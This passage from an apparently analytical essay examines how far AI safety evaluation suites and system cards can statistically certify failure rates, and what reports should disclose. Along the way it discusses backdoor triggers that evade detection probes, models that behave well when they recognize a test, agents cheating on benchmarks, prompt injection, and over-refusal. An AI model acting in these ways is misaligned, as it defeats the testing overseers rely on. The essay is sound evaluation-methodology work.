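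$$\frac{18}{\gamma^2\varepsilon_R^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

samples from deployment and as many from the test distribution. The number no longer depends on how rare the trigger is in tests. For $\gamma = 0.8$, an error of one percentage point and $\eta = 5\%$, it comes to about 1.5 million.

The formula doesn't hold as generally as Srivastava states. Take a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, and a model that fails only under a trigger present in 1% of deployment inputs. Srivastava's correction for the probe's mistakes then gives an estimated failure rate of about −0.8%, even with unlimited deployment data. The part of the formula that estimates how common the trigger is in deployment does work, and it is the same correction testers use for an imperfect judge. Finding out that a trigger is common in deployment would be valuable, since the tester could then test the model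 under that condition. But a probe can't certify a one-in-a-million failure rate with few samples, because the sample size in the formula grows with the square of the precision. The probe also has to detect the right trigger, which the tester may not know about.

These lower bounds describe the worst models anyone could construct, and Srivastava says they don't imply that typical trained models behave this way. Existing methods for detecting planted triggers look for patterns that these worst-case constructions lack, such as a cluster in the model's internal activity. Jones and colleagues' results also suggest that many real failures leave traces, because queries that almost never cause a failure still have measurable elicitation probabilities, and these often rise smoothly toward the worst cases. This is much more encouraging for accidental failures than for a trigger that someone planted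 deliberately or a model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test.

The cryptographic result matters mainly for security, since ordinary training is unlikely to produce a secret key by accident. The failure in the snow example can occur in an ordinary model, and testing misses it because the test set leaves out a common situation. The remedy is to add snow to the tests, which takes far less work than running a million more in good weather.

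### Reporting the bound and covering the rest

When a tolerance is too strict to certify by testing, the developer should publish the bound that the tests did support and the distribution it applies to, instead of writing that the tests found no failures. For example, after a million clean trials, each scored for all 100 properties, the bound might be about one in 130,000 on every failure rate. For categories that may lie below the boundary, Kaur recommends stating that clean results can't certify them at a feasible scale, and naming the other evidence the developer relies on.

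A separate filter that checks every response before the user sees it can cover part of the gap. If the filter catches 73 out of 73 known failures for each property, the developer can conclude that it misses at most 10% of such failures, with at most a 5% chance that this conclusion is wrong for any of the 100 properties. Multiplying this 10% by the bound on the model's own failure rate gives a bound of about 0.76 in a million on the rate of failures that reach the user, with a combined error probability of at most 10%.

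This works only if the known failures resemble the ones the model will produce. The developer can't assume that the model and the filter fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Similarly, a request strange enough to make the model fail may also make the filter fail.

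Developers can also limit the damage a failure does. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for British nuclear power plants that never accept a claimed failure probability below one in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software, however good the evidence, so plants need separate protection. The same approach would suit the agent that makes 500,000 payments a month. At a failure rate of one in 130,000, about four payments a month could still go wrong, so the developer can require human approval for any payment too large to risk getting wrong.

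## What published evaluation suites can certify

Anyone can work out the most that an evaluation suite could certify without seeing a single result. The answer depends only on how many properties the suite covers and how many independent trials each property gets. The check has four steps:

1. Count the properties that the report makes claims about, $m$.
2. Count the independent trials for each property, $n$.
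3. Assume that every trial passed. With a 5% error budget, the upper bound on the failure rate of one property, taken alone, is $1-0.05^{1/n}$. If the report makes claims about all $m$ properties together, the Bonferroni correction raises the bound on each to $1-(0.05/m)^{1/n}$.
4. Compare these bounds with what the report says.

A perfect record is the best case, so any failures make the bounds worse.

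The table applies the first three steps to the two suites built on published behavior specifications and to three others. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) contains prompts for 314 risks named in government regulations and company policies. Kaur examined a 2,100-question Chinese version of SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test. *Automated Behavioral Audit* describes Anthropic's main alignment test, in which one model prompts the model under test and another scores the conversation. The table also includes a hypothetical suite that spends one long adversarial conversation on each of 205 rules.

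| Suite | Properties | Trials for each | Bound for one property alone | Bound for all together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation per rule | 205 | 1 | 95% | 99.98% |
| Guo and Wolfe, OpenAI's specification | 225 | about 3 | 63% | 94% |
| Zeng and colleagues | 314 | about 18 | 15% | 38% |
| *SpecEval*, OpenAI's specification | 46 | 20 | 14% | 29% |
| SafetyBench, Chinese version | 7 | 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
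| *Automated Behavioral Audit* | about 30 | 2,300 | 0.13% | 0.28% |

Anthropic's audit does so well because it scores every session on all of the roughly 30 dimensions, while each prompt in the other suites counts toward only one property.

### A good average from three prompts per clause

OpenAI's Model Spec Evals has 596 prompts for 225 clauses, so most clauses get two or three. Each prompt is a short conversation that tests one clause. In one, the developer tells the model to reply only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. Only a response with exactly one haiku passes. GPT-5 Thinking grades each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the response complies if the median is 6 or 7. The five grades count as one trial because they all concern the same response.

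The suite gives a fairly precise overall score. GPT-5 Thinking complied on 89% of the prompts and GPT-4o on 72%. If the prompts are independent, the margin of error on the higher score is about 2.5 percentage points, so chance can't explain the 17-point gap. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%, and chance could easily explain the two-point difference from GPT-5 Thinking.

The scores for single clauses are less reliable. A model that breaks a clause a third of the time has a 30% chance of passing all three prompts. If a model complied 89% of the time on every clause, about 30% of the clauses with three prompts would show at least one failure, and a ranking of clauses by score would mostly reflect chance.

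Failures are much stronger evidence than passes here. If a model fails all three prompts for a clause, the tester can conclude that the model's failure rate on such prompts is above 6%, even after correcting for 225 clauses. Three prompts can therefore show that a model exceeds a 5% tolerance, but they can never certify that it complies.

Guo and Wolfe describe the suite as a "zoomed-out, low-resolution view" and don't claim that it certifies any clause. They say that OpenAI has other tests with much higher resolution on particular issues. They also warn readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores aren't weighted by importance or by how often each situation comes up. The prompts describe simple everyday situations and leave out adversarial ones. So applying the fourth step to their report reveals no overclaim, but a reader would be wrong to rely on a perfect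 score on one clause.

Certifying every clause at a tolerance of even 10% would take 80 clean prompts per clause, or 18,000 in all, about 30 times the size of the suite. For some clauses there is a much cheaper improvement. One of the 225 requires the model to follow all applicable instructions, which is relevant to nearly every response. If a grader checked all 596 responses for that clause and found no violation, the bound would fall from 63% to 0.5% alone, and from 94% to 1.4% with the correction. This requires no new responses, only more grading. (Most of the prompts target other clauses, though, so they would put little pressure on this one.)

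### More prompts per rule

*SpecEval* tests whether a developer's models follow the developer's own specification, using one of those same models as the judge. Anthropic scored 82%, OpenAI 76% and Google 64%. Each average covers hundreds of prompts, but each statement in a specification gets 20. Passing all 20 is some evidence of compliance with a statement, but a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 points, even if the prompts are a random sample.

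A language model proposed and scored many candidate prompts for each statement, and the researchers picked 20 with evenly spread scores to get both compliant and noncompliant responses. This is a sensible way to compare models, but the prompts aren't a random sample of what any group of users would ask. The 14% failure rate in the table therefore applies only to prompts selected in the same way.

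The wording of a rule can also make models fail for behavior that nobody would object to. OpenAI's specification tells models to try to prevent imminent harm, but to give only generic advice and to acknowledge a lack of expertise. The judges marked several models as noncompliant for explaining how to perform CPR. *SpecEval* treats this as a fault in the statement. A model that withheld the instructions would have been certified as complying with it.

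AIR-Bench is an older suite built for coverage. It groups 314 risks into 45 broad categories, and the most complete earlier benchmark it examined addressed only 71% of those categories. It tested 22 models, whose average refusal rates ranged from 15% to 89%. AIR-Bench also notes that refusing everything may not be ideal, since safety requirements differ between jurisdictions and uses.

Its 18 prompts per risk provide less evidence than 18 independent prompts would. Language models and human experts wrote 5 to 10 base prompts for each risk, then reworded each one twice, once in an uncommon dialect and once with an appeal to authority. With three versions of each, 18 prompts suggests about six base prompts per risk. If the three versions always passed or failed together, a perfect record would bound the failure rate at 39% for one risk alone and 77% for all 314 together, compared with 15% and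 38% if all 18 prompts were independent.

Making claims only about the 45 broad categories would give much tighter bounds. Each category has about 126 prompts on average, and if the trials were independent and all clean, the bound would be 2.3% for a single category and 5.3% when all 45 are certified together. But each certificate would then cover an average over several risks. Within hate speech, for example, most models refused requests that targeted people's age, while many often complied when the target was genetic information, gender or occupation.

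A tester could instead use the budget for depth, with one long adversarial conversation per rule. Suppose the model breaks a rule in 4 of 205 conversations. The average failure rate is 2.0%, with an upper bound of about 4.4%, which is a useful result. But for any one of the 201 rules the model didn't break, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 95%. A failed attack by a skilled tester can be stronger evidence than that bound suggests, but only with control experiments on reference models.

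### Kaur's audit of eight safety suites

Kaur calculated how likely each of eight suites would be to detect that a new model fails 0.5% of the time when an old one fails 1% of the time. The probability ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, which has 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, which has 2,100. It was 18.7% for HarmBench and 22.6% for AdvBench. More common failures are easier to compare, and half of the suites have at least an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 8% to 4%.

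Kaur also calculated the chance that a model with a given failure rate completes a whole suite without a failure. For a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance is 73.1% on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, and 12.2% on SafetyBench. Reducing that chance below 5% would take 2,995 prompts, more than any of the eight suites has.

These figures depend only on the number of prompts and on assumed failure rates, so they don't rank the suites by quality. They also put very different tests on one scale. XSTest uses 250 harmless requests to check whether a model refuses too much, while a failure on SafetyBench is a wrong multiple-choice answer. SafetyBench has the best bounds of the single-purpose suites in the table, but those bounds only cover what a model knows about safety, and a model that picks the right answer on a test can still behave badly.

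Kaur uses the same arithmetic to order claims by strength. Suppose a developer worries that a model fails 1% of the time but would accept a rate of 0.5%. It takes 458 prompts without a failure to cut the odds of the worrying rate against the acceptable one by a factor of ten, so AdvBench's 520 are enough. If the worrying rate is 0.01% and the acceptable rate is again half that, the same claim takes 46,049 prompts. The developer could then claim only that the failure rate is at most one in 174, the upper bound that any clean run on AdvBench supports.

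All of this requires the report to give the numbers of trials and failures. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from large developers, dated 2023 to May 2025, Kaur found only one rate of harmful responses reported with both exact numbers. None of the nine gave enough information to tell how strongly the trials were related. A reader would have to stop at step two for most of those documents.

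Kaur's remedy is a reporting template with 22 fields, which a developer fills in once for each category of harm. The fields include the trial unit, the exact counts, the correlation between related prompts and the strongest claim the result supports. There is no field for the number of categories the developer is reporting on. A developer who completed the template for 45 categories would publish 45 separate 95% bounds, and if the tests were independent, the chance that at least one was false could be as high as 90%. Adding a field for the number of categories would let readers correct for this. Kaur does recommend that developers register the categories before testing, which would stop them from reducing the number after seeing the results.

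### System cards and a public tracker

Developers publish much of their safety evidence in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 states several of its main conclusions as comparisons. The model refused malicious coding and computer-use requests at rates comparable to those of recent Claude models. It was also the company's most robust model yet on an outside test of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. These comparisons can help a customer choose between models, but they don't certify any failure rate.

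The card also includes a result that a report limited to "pass" and "fail" would misclassify. In a test of automated influence campaigns, a version of the model trained only to be helpful scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its risk thresholds. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models and the people being influenced were simulated.

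The small bounds for Anthropic's automated audit also need some adjustment. *Automated Behavioral Audit* reports 2,300 sessions per model, two for each of about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. If both sessions from a scenario always had the same outcome, the bound for all 30 dimensions together would rise from 0.28% to 0.55%. Many behaviors also come up in only some of the scenarios. A behavior relevant to a tenth of the sessions has 230 trials, and its bound is 2.7%. That is still far lower than the bound from three prompts per clause. A tester would also have to fix a cutoff on each dimension's scale in advance, so that every session counts as a pass or a failure.

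A harder problem is whether the model behaved in testing as it would in real use. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) writes that the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, signals inside the model linked a belief that it was being tested to a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post's main complaint is that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behavior. Anthropic deserves credit for measuring the share, but without an estimate of the effect, a reader can't turn a clean audit into a bound on failures in deployment.

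The AI security company Gray Swan, an outside tester, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks and 78 model releases. Its headline measure of cheating by agents is an average over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. An agent that cheated 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would get the same score.

The tracker's front page gives scores without the number of runs behind them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. If each of the 25 scenarios had only one variant, there would be 125 runs, and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%, so some scenarios must have had more runs. To certify all 25 scenarios together at a tolerance of 5%, Gray Swan would need 122 clean runs of each,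 or 3,050 per model.

Readers will also use the tracker to rank models. The cheating benchmark covers 20 models, or 190 pairs. If all 20 were equally good, comparing every pair at an uncorrected 5% level would produce about nine or ten apparent differences by chance.

Gray Swan reports much more about its public attack competitions, and its figures show how much the success rate depends on whether a trial is one message or one participant. In November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke the models' safeguards 157,308 times, a success rate of 2.8% per message. But 1,179 of the participants, or 26%, succeeded at least once. The rate per participant is more relevant to a company worried about one determined attacker.

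### Official requirements

In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan examines which rules require developers to show that their models follow a specification. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers submit their specifications to the EU's AI Office. They may also have to document how well their models follow the parts related to systemic risks, such as harmful manipulation, but probably not the rest. This documentation would include risk thresholds and evaluations. In the United States, an executive order requires language models bought by the federal government to be truthful and open about ideological judgments, and official guidance lists information that agencies can request from sellers, but neither document covers other behaviors.

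Chan's account covers which behaviors developers must document, but not how sure they must be. Requiring developers to submit evaluations doesn't by itself set the required level of certainty. Two developers could both report that a model passed every test of manipulation, one after 20 trials and the other after 20,000. Drug trials avoid this problem because the conventional limit on the chance of wrongly declaring success is known before any patient enrolls. A regulator who wants comparable evidence about AI models would have to set a tolerance and an error budget, and specify whether the budget applies to each behavior or to the whole list.

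Voluntary reporting also has gaps. Chan points out that the system card for GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, discusses avoiding destructive actions on data but doesn't clearly evaluate whether the model pauses to ask for approval when it should. He proposes that system cards report an evaluation for every behavior in the specification or explain why there isn't one. He also doubts that readers can learn much from a figure like 95% adherence, which may be low only because the behavior is hard to instill.

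Chan warns that pressure to demonstrate adherence could lead developers to write vaguer rules or leave out difficult ones. Statistical testing adds to this incentive, because a shorter list needs fewer trials and a vague rule is easier to pass. The best protection is probably to publish the specification before testing and keep untested rules on the list, marked as untested.

### What a report should disclose

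Most of the information that a reader needs already exists when a developer finishes testing. A report on any suite should give:

- every property tested, including those left out of the headline results, and when the developer fixed the list
- the tolerance for each property and the total error budget
- whether the claim covers each property separately, the whole list or only the average, and which correction the developer used
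- what counts as one trial, with exact numbers of trials and failures for each property
- where the prompts came from, how many share a template, and how many responses the developer sampled from each
- who or what graded the responses, and how often that grader misses failures or flags good responses for each property
- an upper bound for every property, including those with no failures
- how many model versions the developer tested, how many times it repeated a test, and what rule decided when to stop
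- how the test situations differ from real use, and how often the model seemed to recognize a test
- the properties that nobody tested or that no affordable test could certify, and the other safeguards that cover them
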